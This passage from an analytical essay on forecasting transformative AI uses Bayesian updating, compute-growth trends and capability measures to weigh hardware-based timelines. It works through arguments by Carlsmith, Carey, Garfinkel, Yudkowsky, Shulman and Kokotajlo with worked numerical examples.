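where P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has appeared, and ¬E means that it hasn't. The right-hand side is the average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, and her belief today has to equal that average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave the rule its name in an essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

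If rapid growth in compute makes an early date for TAI more probable, slow growth has to make it less probable. Forecasters break this rule if they treat rapid growth as a sign that TAI is near and slow growth as a sign that developers have found more efficient methods, so that TAI is near anyway. Yudkowsky's "Conservation of Expected Evidence" illustrates the same mistake with a complaint made in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee wrote that accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches would pretend to be good.

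The rule requires the expected change in a belief to be zero, but it still allows someone to predict which way the belief will probably move. People often think it forbids such predictions, and Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* why this is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure which candidate won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence will go up. The 1% chance that it falls by 99 points exactly balances the 99% chance that it rises by one point.

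A forecaster should generally expect evidence to move her forecast towards the truth. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes someone who starts out giving a hypothesis a 50% chance. Evidence moves her, on average, to 60% if the hypothesis is true and to 40% if it is false. Since she thinks the two equally likely, her expected belief is still 50%.

Carlsmith's essay is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but its arithmetic applies equally well to arrival dates. He describes someone in 2023 who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 still seems abstract to her, so she guesses that she would be at only 20% after seeing a scary smart version, and she reports 18%.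 When the model arrives and is as good as she expected, she jumps to 50%.

Somebody could take her money. In 2023 she would agree that, if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, she would sell for $30 a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe, since she expected such a ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50. (Collecting on this particular bet would be difficult.)

Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that someone would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he encountered such a system, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

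Forecasters can easily make the mistake of waiting for hardware evidence that they already expect to get. For example, a forecaster might give TAI by 2035 a 10% chance, while being 80% sure that training compute will keep growing at its present pace until 2030. If seeing that growth would raise her forecast to 25%, she should already be at 20% or more, because 0.8 × 25% = 20% even if she gives TAI by 2035 no chance otherwise.

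The rule also limits how often a belief can grow by a large factor. If p is the current probability and q is the chance that it will later reach at least x times p, the average later belief is at least q × x × p. Since that average equals p, q can't be more than 1/x. A forecaster at 10% for 2035 should expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%, and at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith warns against using this limit as a reason to update slowly. If the old number was a bad one, it's better to drop it than to change it gradually for the sake of consistency.

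Some beliefs drift in a predictable direction without any error. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a woman is in a boat heading down a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being large enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after one mile. She will probably see no sign and raise her estimate of the risk to 10%, though she will still expect to survive. But there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and lower her estimate to zero, so the average of her possible later estimates is still 8%.

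*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* points out that the passage of time is often evidence in itself, so a forecast can rationally change even when nothing else has happened. Each year without TAI counts against some hypotheses about how it will arrive more than against others.

### A worked example with two hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% to each of two hypotheses and expects effective compute to grow by 1 OOM a year. Under hypothesis A, enough effective compute will produce TAI, and the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 OOMs. Under hypothesis B, TAI depends on an essential idea that is still missing. Researchers have a 1% chance of finding it each year, regardless of compute, and TAI arrives as soon as they do. All these numbers are illustrative.

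In the first year, A gives TAI a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance, and B gives it a 1% chance. The average is about 4.7%.

Six years then pass without TAI. Under A, developers have searched half of the range, so the probability of finding nothing was 6/12, or 50%. Under B it was 0.99⁶, or about 94%. The likelihood ratio is 50 to 94, and belief in A falls from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.94) ≈ 35%.

But the chance of TAI in the next year has gone up. If A is true, the requirement now lies somewhere in the remaining 6 OOMs, and the next year's growth will cover a sixth of them. The chance is therefore 0.35 × 1/6 + 0.65 × 0.01, or about 6.5%.

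| Years without TAI | Belief in A | Chance of TAI in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 44% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 35% | 6.4% |
| 9 | 21% | 7.9% |
| 11 | 9% | 9.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 1.0% |

So a forecaster can become less confident in scaling each year and still think that TAI is more likely next year than ever before. This holds until the end of A's range, when A is ruled out and only B's 1% remains. Her updates are consistent with the conservation rule. At the start, she has a 95.3% chance of seeing no TAI in the first year, which would lower her belief in A to 48.1%, and a 4.7% chance of seeing TAI arrive, which would raise it to 89%. The weighted average is 50%, her starting belief.

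The rise in the last column depends on spreading the probability evenly over the possible requirements. Someone who had put all of A's probability on the next 6 OOMs would have started with an 8.8% chance of TAI in the first year and been down to 1% after six years. A forecaster who expects TAI from the next few training runs therefore has to abandon that forecast much sooner than one who thinks TAI might take 12 OOMs.

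Compute growth hasn't yet been evidence for either hypothesis, because both assume the same rate. It has, however, made the absence of TAI a test of hypothesis A. If effective compute had not grown over those six years, the absence of TAI would have been almost no evidence about whether scaling works.

If growth slows to 0.25 OOM a year after the sixth year, the chance of TAI in the next year falls from 6.4% to about 2.1%, because under A that year's growth covers only 1/24 of the remaining range. The chance over the next ten years falls from 41% to 21%. The probability of A stays at 35% if the slowdown was equally likely under both hypotheses, which might be the case if a shortage of chips or electricity caused it.

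The revision would be different if companies had stopped expanding because their larger models were not much better than the old ones. If that result is three times as probable under B as under A, belief in A drops to 15% and the chance of TAI in the next year drops to 1.5%. A forecaster who reads only that compute growth has slowed can't tell which of these revisions to make.

Slow growth also prolongs the disagreement. One more year without TAI would reduce belief in A from 35% to 31% if growth is 1 OOM a year, but only to 34% if growth is 0.25 OOM a year.

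### Carey and Garfinkel on the 2018 trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the web version of its *AI and Compute* analysis, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, or roughly tenfold a year. According to OpenAI, this was mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The company thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and urged people to prepare for much more capable systems.

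Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford the rising cost of the largest AI experiments. Computation was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, at about $10 million. At that rate, costs would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. They would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six years. The US government had spent about the same share of GDP on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips might extend the trend by another three or four years.

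But he also found that the trend could pass important milestones before the money ran out, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median published estimate of the brain's compute is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the simulation would take about 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. The compute needed to simulate the brain's evolution was still decades away. Carey's analysis therefore implies a few years in which TAI is unusually likely, followed by much slower progress if it doesn't come.

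Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argues that rapid growth in compute is more naturally read as a reason for pessimism about AI progress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that general AI in the near term was plausible. Garfinkel replied that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced and how long the growth could last. Researchers in other fields usually treat such news as bad. For example, spending on drug research has grown exponentially while progress in developing new drugs has stayed steady, and the pharmaceutical industry sees this as a reason to worry.

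The two readings differ mainly in what the forecaster holds fixed when she gets new evidence. Suppose she thought compute was growing by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, then learns that it is actually growing by 1.0.

Suppose a forecaster bases her estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI on the brain, which gives her a fixed number of FLOP. If that number is four orders of magnitude above current levels, the hardware news substantially shortens her forecast, from 13 years to 4.

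If she goes by what AI systems can do, she might think that TAI will take another 12 years of progress like that since 2012. Before the news, she would have translated this into 3.6 more OOMs of compute, but now she has to translate it into 12. At the current pace the wait is still 12 years, but nobody can keep up that pace for so long. Raising spending from $10 million to $200 billion adds only 4.3 OOMs, and cheaper chips would add one to three more over that time. The total of 5.3 to 7.3 OOMs would have been enough under her old estimate, but it falls well short of the 12 she now expects TAI to need.

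Garfinkel grants in a footnote that someone could defend the optimistic reading, but they would need to estimate the brain's compute independently, show that developers would reach that amount before growth stopped, and argue that having it would be nearly sufficient. He doubts that anyone could make all three steps convincing. A weakness of his own argument is that it assumes people in 2018 could judge how far AI had come. If they underrated what those systems could do, compute had produced more progress than they thought. This would be hard to settle from 2018 data because no good measure of general capability existed yet.

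The growth soon slowed. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that it had stalled and estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have taken an experiment about 100 times the size of the language model GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

According to a reader's comment under Carlsmith's essay, some people at the time extended OpenAI's trend line to training runs costing about $1 trillion in 2025, and concluded that the field would enter a long slump unless general AI came first. Training compute was in fact doubling every 6 to 10 months rather than every 3.4 months. Garfinkel's reasoning then applies in reverse, because slower growth means each unit of compute had produced more progress and more room for growth remained.

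Training runs roughly reached Carey's childhood milestone with Grok 4, a few years later than OpenAI's trend implied. Anyone who gave that milestone a lot of weight should now give it less.

### A slowdown around 2030

The argument about affordability also applies to more recent, larger projections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Carey had treated $200 billion as the most a government could spend.

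Vladimir Nesov expects scaling to slow at about that point. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that funding can't grow fast enough to sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After the slowdown, repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050. The growth rates given earlier imply a similar date. Five years at fivefold growth add 3.5 OOMs to training compute. If spending then stays flat and only price-performance improves, at 1.49-fold a year, the next 3.5 OOMs take 20 years.

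Nesov adds that natural text for training will run out around the same time. He also sees signs that current methods of training models to reason mostly bring out abilities the models already had. If so, developers can't count on that kind of training to replace the lost growth.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027, partly because of how companies now train language models. They first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching good answers. This second stage used little compute at first, so companies could expand it without raising the total much. If predicting text takes 10 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 11 to 20, and expanding it tenfold again raises the total from 20 to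 110. On this view, part of the recent progress came from a low-compute expansion that companies can't repeat.

Construction times support the same conclusion, because the largest sites can take longer than the usual two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that Meta expects its 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

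Suppose, as in hypothesis A, that the requirement is spread over the next 12 OOMs, and that effective compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year for four years and by 0.2 after that. The four fast years cover 2.8 OOMs, so TAI has a 23% chance of arriving in that time. The following 20 years cover 4 OOMs and add 33 percentage points. With steady growth of 0.7, developers would cover the whole range in about 17 years. The slowdown doesn't change the chance of TAI in the next four years, but it moves a great deal of probability from the 2030s to the second half of the century. A forecaster who then says TAI is likely to come either soon or much later is describing her distribution, not hedging.

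A forecaster should make this change when the argument for a slowdown persuades her, and not again when the slowdown arrives. If her forecast already includes the slowdown, a fall in growth in 2030 should hardly affect it, but she should be surprised if growth continues.

Rapid compute growth past 2030 would be surprising and informative because, by both Nesov's and Josh You's arguments, spending could sustain it only if AI had already become enormously valuable. Suppose a forecaster gives TAI by 2035 a 20% chance. She thinks compute has a 60% chance of continuing to grow quickly past 2030 if TAI is that close, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing such growth would raise her forecast from 20% to 50%. Seeing rapid growth end would lower it to about 11%.

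Slower hardware growth doesn't slow AI progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from larger scale. If compute growth fell to a quarter of its present rate and other sources of progress continued as before, overall progress would fall to about half its present rate, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. But the other sources would probably slow too, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

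Some recent evidence suggests that efficiency can make up part of a shortfall. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold. More hardware accounts for the first figure, so something else must have contributed a factor of about 1.8. But the second figure measures how much work existing kinds of AI can do, and a developer could run many more agents without any of them becoming more capable.

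### Capability gained per unit of compute

A chart of training compute does little to show whether scaling is sufficient for transformative AI or an essential idea is missing, since companies could keep buying chips in either case. The capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute is more useful evidence. That gain should hold up if scaling is sufficient, but if an essential idea is missing, it should at some point shrink as models approach the limit of what existing methods can do.

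METR's time horizon is one way to measure AI progress. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, one of 214 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates put the doubling time above 89 days. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the system to succeed 80% of the time.

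Dividing the number of doublings per year by the yearly growth in training compute gives a rough estimate of the doublings per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, a doubling every 196 days works out to about 2.7 doublings per OOM, and a doubling every four months to a little over four.

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has also sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That is an increase from roughly 11 points per OOM of training compute to 21.

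So the return on training compute has risen on both measures. If a forecaster thinks such a rise is twice as probable under A as under B, her belief in A goes from the worked example's 35% to 52%, a larger change than any chart of compute growth would justify. She might reasonably choose a smaller ratio. People who think an idea is missing can reply that the tests mostly contain tasks that existing methods can learn, so good results are about as probable under B as under A.

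The division is also less precise than it looks. Since late 2024, developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before they answer. Part of the apparent rise in return may therefore come from compute that the training figures leave out. Developers also don't publish training compute for many of the newest models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

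Better methods probably account for another part. A forecaster could count the success of reasoning models as support for scaling, because they belong to the same family as earlier language models. She could instead treat them as a new idea and conclude that researchers find such ideas more often than she thought. In the worked example, she would then raise B's yearly chance. Raising it from 1% to 3% increases the chance of TAI in the seventh year from 6.4% to 8.1%, or from 2.1% to 3.4% if compute slows. Either interpretation brings TAI closer, but hardware matters less under the second.

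In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (March 2026) corrected an error that had inflated recent time horizons by up to a quarter. This matters little for the trend, since the correction is at most about a third of a doubling. The shortage of long tasks in METR's tests is a more serious problem. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With a doubling every four months, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would become about 45 hours by September. The current tasks can't reliably distinguish that growth from no progress, so forecasters can learn little from them about whether the trend is continuing.

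The Epoch index can still measure progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's new flagship scored 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to the established rate, so it should hardly change the forecast of anyone who expected the trend to continue. But nobody knows what score would correspond to TAI. The index's points are based on the difficulty of the tests, so a model might gain 15 of them without becoming able to do any particular job.

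Forecasters would learn more from longer and less artificial tasks. In METR's pilot survey, the hypothetical result that brought superforecasters and experts closest together was AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Given that result, the superforecasters would have raised their median probability of a threefold speed-up from 8% to 18%, while the experts would have stayed at about 20%. The survey had only 18 participants, so a few different answers could change these medians. A working month is about 170 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, AI systems should reach month-long tasks in the first half of 2027. Forecasters can write down now how much they would change their forecasts if that happens and if it doesn't.

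## The objection that missing ideas, not hardware, set the date

Hypothesis B in the worked example, under which TAI has to wait for an essential idea, is a common objection to dating AI by its hardware. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. TAI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet.
2. Growth in computing power doesn't determine when somebody will have it.
3. So a trend in computing power can't show when TAI will arrive.

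Even if the idea really is missing and keeps its own schedule, hardware can still matter. If TAI needs both an idea and a certain amount of compute, it has to wait for whichever comes later. Provided the two are independent,

P(TAI by 2040) = P(enough compute by 2040) × P(idea by 2040).

A forecaster who puts these at 60% and 50% gives TAI by 2040 a 30% chance. If good news about hardware raises the 60% to 90%, her forecast should rise to 45%. Such news stops mattering only when she is already almost sure there will be enough compute, as in hypothesis B. The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the compute trend can't date TAI by itself.

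The argument also doesn't imply that TAI is far away. If researchers have a 1% chance of finding the missing idea each year, the median wait is 69 years, but at 5% a year it is less than 14. The argument gives no reason to prefer either rate, and people who make it have forecast very different dates.

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. The article responded to Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence around 2045. Allen and Greaves pointed out that Kurzweil's date required software to improve as much as hardware. They thought that running existing programs faster would not be enough, and that writing much cleverer ones would take a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.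 *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post from the same month, quotes both sides at length.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary by a project that studies AI timelines, lists three ways Allen and Greaves thought the software could arise: from a detailed understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries such as long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between nerve cells), and they saw no sign that it was speeding up exponentially. They argued that even a perfect scan of a brain would not show how its parts behave. AI research also seemed to them a long way from building a mind from scratch, and its progress wasn't speeding up.

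This objection rests on an idea called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about something like the brain, the next level of explanation gets more complicated, so each step in understanding takes more work than the last. Faster computers might then only keep progress steady.

Allen and Greaves had said that trends like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered that individual technologies do reach their limits, as the shrinking of vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, but that researchers then work harder on a replacement and the wider trend continues. He compared that trend to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of a single particle.

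That comparison works well for price-performance, which averages over thousands of projects, but much less well for a single missing discovery, where there is nothing to average.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain must be less complicated than Allen claimed. He estimated that the genome encodes the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. That is at least a million connections for every byte, so most of the wiring must repeat the same patterns. This limits how long a description of the brain needs to be, but a short description can still be hard to find, as some short mathematical proofs have been.

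AI Impacts was not persuaded that Allen had proved his case. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, we can't tell whether researchers will reach it by a given year without measuring both the speed and the distance. The same objection applies to Kurzweil, who had measured only the speed of hardware progress.

Fifteen years later, one part of the 2011 argument looks wrong, because developers built language models from scratch without first needing a theory of human cognition. Kurzweil had made roughly this point when he noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. It is still unclear whether the same approach can produce human-level AI, and Allen and Greaves's deadline of 2045 is almost two decades away.

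### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes a different objection to hardware forecasts. In a long imaginary dialogue, he argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and finally Open Philanthropy, whose report by Cotra had appeared the year before. He thinks the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute someone with a given level of knowledge would need to build one.

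Let C(t) be the compute available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the least compute that would be enough with that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

C(t) = R(K(t)).

The computing power available, C, rises over time, while the computing power needed for transformative AI, R, falls because people rarely forget how to do things. The two lines should therefore cross one day, but only C has ever been plotted, and nobody can tell from C alone when that will happen. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were confirmed, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

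Cotra would say that she had estimated R, using the brain. Yudkowsky answers that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know something about how differently brains and chips use energy. They know far less about how a brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will. If they knew more, he thinks, they would find differences just as large and stop comparing the brain's computation with AGI's.

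The wattage analogy works well against Moravec's method, which matched the brain's operations per second to those of a supercomputer. It is less convincing against estimates based on AI systems. Loss falls along a measured curve as training compute grows, but no comparable curve relates a model's performance to its wattage across generations of chips. However, the loss curve describes current methods, which Yudkowsky expects to change.

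Yudkowsky also thinks that estimating the computation AGI needs from the most efficient method known today will probably give too high a figure, because researchers are likely to find a better method. He recalls that around 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation performed by evolving brains, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. Yudkowsky thought the figure was far too high. He had no idea that gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors) would turn out to be the more efficient method, but he only needed to expect that researchers would find something better than blind evolution.

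He also gives a reason to think the requirement could be lower than the brain's figure. Nerve cells are slow, with most firing well under 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible. A skilled enough programmer should therefore be able to build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain does.

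Cotra's model allows for better methods by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that future developers will use computing power in ways she can't foresee, rather than follow her imagined route more efficiently. He then applied the halving rate to the past. It implies that algorithms became only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 50 times the compute could have reproduced the AI of 2021 using techniques from before deep learning. It also implies that methods from before 2017 could have matched the language model GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He found both implausible. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy protests that its model fits the past very well, and Yudkowsky admits that he can't predict how it would explain this.

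His test does expose a weakness in using one smooth rate. Halving times are measured on tasks that both old and new methods can do, but the most important new methods could do things that the old ones couldn't do with any affordable amount of compute. A forecaster could keep Cotra's rate as a reasonable average and still accept that the requirement may sometimes drop by several orders of magnitude at once.

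The dialogue is less fair about the date itself. Yudkowsky cites a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. He has Open Philanthropy reply that its method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years, which would make the thirty-year gap a coincidence. Some readers also thought he had misrepresented Moravec, whose book put human-level machines about 40 years away, in 2028, not 2010.

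Yudkowsky doesn't offer a better forecast, because he doubts that anyone will be able to time AGI until it is about two years away, and perhaps not even then. He notes that some people were still saying powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years off two years before they arrived. Astral Codex Ten reports that he rejects Cotra's method but still expects AI earlier than she does. He has offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

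Allen and Greaves thought AGI was distant because the knowledge to build it was missing, while Yudkowsky thinks new knowledge will reduce the computing power it requires. Someone who stops trusting a model with a median of 2052 should spread her forecast more widely, which adds probability to both near and far years. To move the median later, she needs another argument, such as evidence that discoveries in AI are becoming rarer.

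### What to do with an unknown requirement

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI forecasting for many years, replied in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue. He accepted that nobody knows the requirement, but he thought hardware could still be very informative about the date. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so it makes sense to pay most attention to compute.

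Shulman also puts rough bounds on how much computation is required. A system with less computation behind it than an insect's brain is unlikely to be generally intelligent. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so the computation it used should be more than enough. One could object that evolution was extremely lucky on Earth and that observers only find themselves on lucky planets, but Shulman thinks the fossil record and similar evidence can mostly answer this. He would spread the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between these bounds, so how quickly AI developers cross that range matters a great deal.

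Figures already given can illustrate his argument. Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Cotra's evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a gap of 14.3 OOMs. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in that gap, the chance of reaching it in the next ten years equals the share of the gap that training compute covers in that time.

| Growth in training compute over ten years | OOMs covered | Chance of reaching the requirement |
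|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 20 months, as before 2010 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 0.7 OOM a year for four years, then 0.2 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 0.7 OOM a year throughout | 7.0 | 49% |

In the middle row, 20 of the 28 percentage points fall in the first four years. We can therefore reach Shulman's conclusion, that rapid spending on compute concentrates probability in the years when it happens, without knowing the requirement. Better algorithms would increase the chances in all three rows.

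The calculation assumes that methods like today's could produce transformative AI with some amount of computation within the range. A sceptic who gives that assumption a 50% chance should halve every figure in the last column, then add her estimate of the chance that somebody finds the missing idea.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, questioned the emphasis on compute. A constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, she replied, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean that knowledge grows slowly. She asked whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered people mostly by rearranging their own words, could compete with GPT-3 however far somebody scaled it up. It obviously couldn't. With the ideas behind ELIZA, no amount of compute would have been enough, and a forecaster in 1966 who spread her probability over orders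 of magnitude would have been wasting her time. (How far the better ideas since then depended on better hardware is a separate dispute.)

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, designed a thought experiment to separate one question from everything else in a timeline: whether today's methods would be enough at a much larger scale or would still fall short, as ELIZA's would. Compute and ideas normally improve together, so when somebody expects TAI in 2070, it is hard to tell whether she doubts that today's methods are enough or just thinks that compute will grow slowly.

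In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo holds the ideas fixed and imagines a sudden jump in hardware. In 2016, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth a trillion times as fast, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that in reality took 10²³ FLOP, such as GPT-3 and the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, now have 10³⁵. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody would build TAI by the end of 2020.

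Kokotajlo describes five possible projects. One is to enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on all 30,000 games in an online shop, as well as on predicting text, images and video. Another is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, almost six orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Its users would build a library of functions for dividing a task into parts, doing each part and checking the results, until thousands of copies worked together like an office. Engineers could also test designs in more detailed simulations that use a million times as much compute, with a program trying thousands of variations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the simulation project would be transformative.

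The remaining two projects bear most directly on missing ideas because they use computation to search for them. In one, researchers could simulate a rough copy of a human brain at about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, run it for a simulated year, change the details and try again. They would have enough computing power for 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains. In the other, they could rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so they would have to be a million times as efficient as nature to stay within their computing budget. Kokotajlo thinks this is plausible. They could start with large-brained land animals, reduce the resources needed to grow big brains, and leave food inside puzzles, much as breeders change dogs faster than natural selection changes wild wolves.

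If either search worked, nobody would need to think of the missing idea in advance. A sceptic who is confident that TAI would not appear has to believe that the idea is so rare that even a search this large would not find it.

Kokotajlo's answer in the post is 90%, and he says it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement and the possibility of problems he hasn't thought of. In later discussion he has used about 80%. One critic put the figure near 70%, with a 90% chance that so much compute would make TAI possible but only an 80% chance that researchers would learn to use it within five years. Kokotajlo thinks the second difficulty shouldn't count, because he wants to know what the ideas are capable of and the fairy is only there to make the question vivid. The same critic doubted that enormous language models would help much, because human text is partly random and nearly all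 of the extra training for a model that large would go toward trying to predict noise.

The answer to Kokotajlo's question can be put directly into Cotra's model. Kokotajlo reads her median for the compute requirement with 2020's knowledge as roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which means a 50% chance that this much compute would be enough. If someone raises that chance to 80% and otherwise keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution, every probability below 10³⁵ is multiplied by 1.6, and the median moves down to the point where Cotra had 31%. Kokotajlo calculates that TAI would then come about ten years earlier, around 2040 instead of 2050. At the 0.4 OOM a year in Cotra's model, that is a reduction of four OOMs in the median requirement.

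Critics pointed out that nobody expected to have 10³⁵ FLOP any time soon. One wrote that showing something could be built for a trillion dollars is no reason to think it could be built for a million. The examples all use close to the full 12 orders of magnitude of extra compute, so perhaps they should raise the probability that about 12 are needed without changing the probability that six or fewer would be enough.

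Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. You hear that your town is building a bridge and guess that it will take between a hundred and a billion tons of steel. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You rule out the enormous figures and spread their probability over all the remaining ones, in proportion to what you believed before, rather than moving it all to the largest figure still allowed.

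A critic's example with two coins shows why spreading ruled-out probability in proportion over the remaining outcomes isn't always right. You score 1 point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin is heads and 3 if it is tails. At the start, the chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin is heads, which rules out 3. Spreading its 25% in proportion would raise the chance of scoring 1 to 67%. But the first coin is still as likely to be heads as before, so the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50% and the chance of scoring 2 rises to 50%.

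Compute could work in the same way. Perhaps TAI within six OOMs depends on some lucky combination of methods, and the fairy's examples are only evidence about plain scaling. A made-up example helps compare the two ways of moving the probability. Someone starts with 20% on the first six OOMs, 30% on the next six, and 50% on everything beyond them. The thought experiment then persuades them that there is an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough.

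| OOMs needed beyond 2020's largest runs | Before | Spread in proportion | All moved to 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| More than 12 | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Kokotajlo replies that the last column looks strange because it gives an average of 10% to each order of magnitude from 7 to 12, then leaves only 20% for all the amounts above 12. He questions why anyone should be so much more confident in 11 than in 13, and thinks that anyone who gives 80% by 12 OOMs should give at least 25% by six. A critic replied that the drop makes sense, because if a trillionfold increase failed, something would be fundamentally wrong and another factor of ten wouldn't fix it. Both arguments have merit, and the right figure for the first six OOMs probably lies between the two columns.

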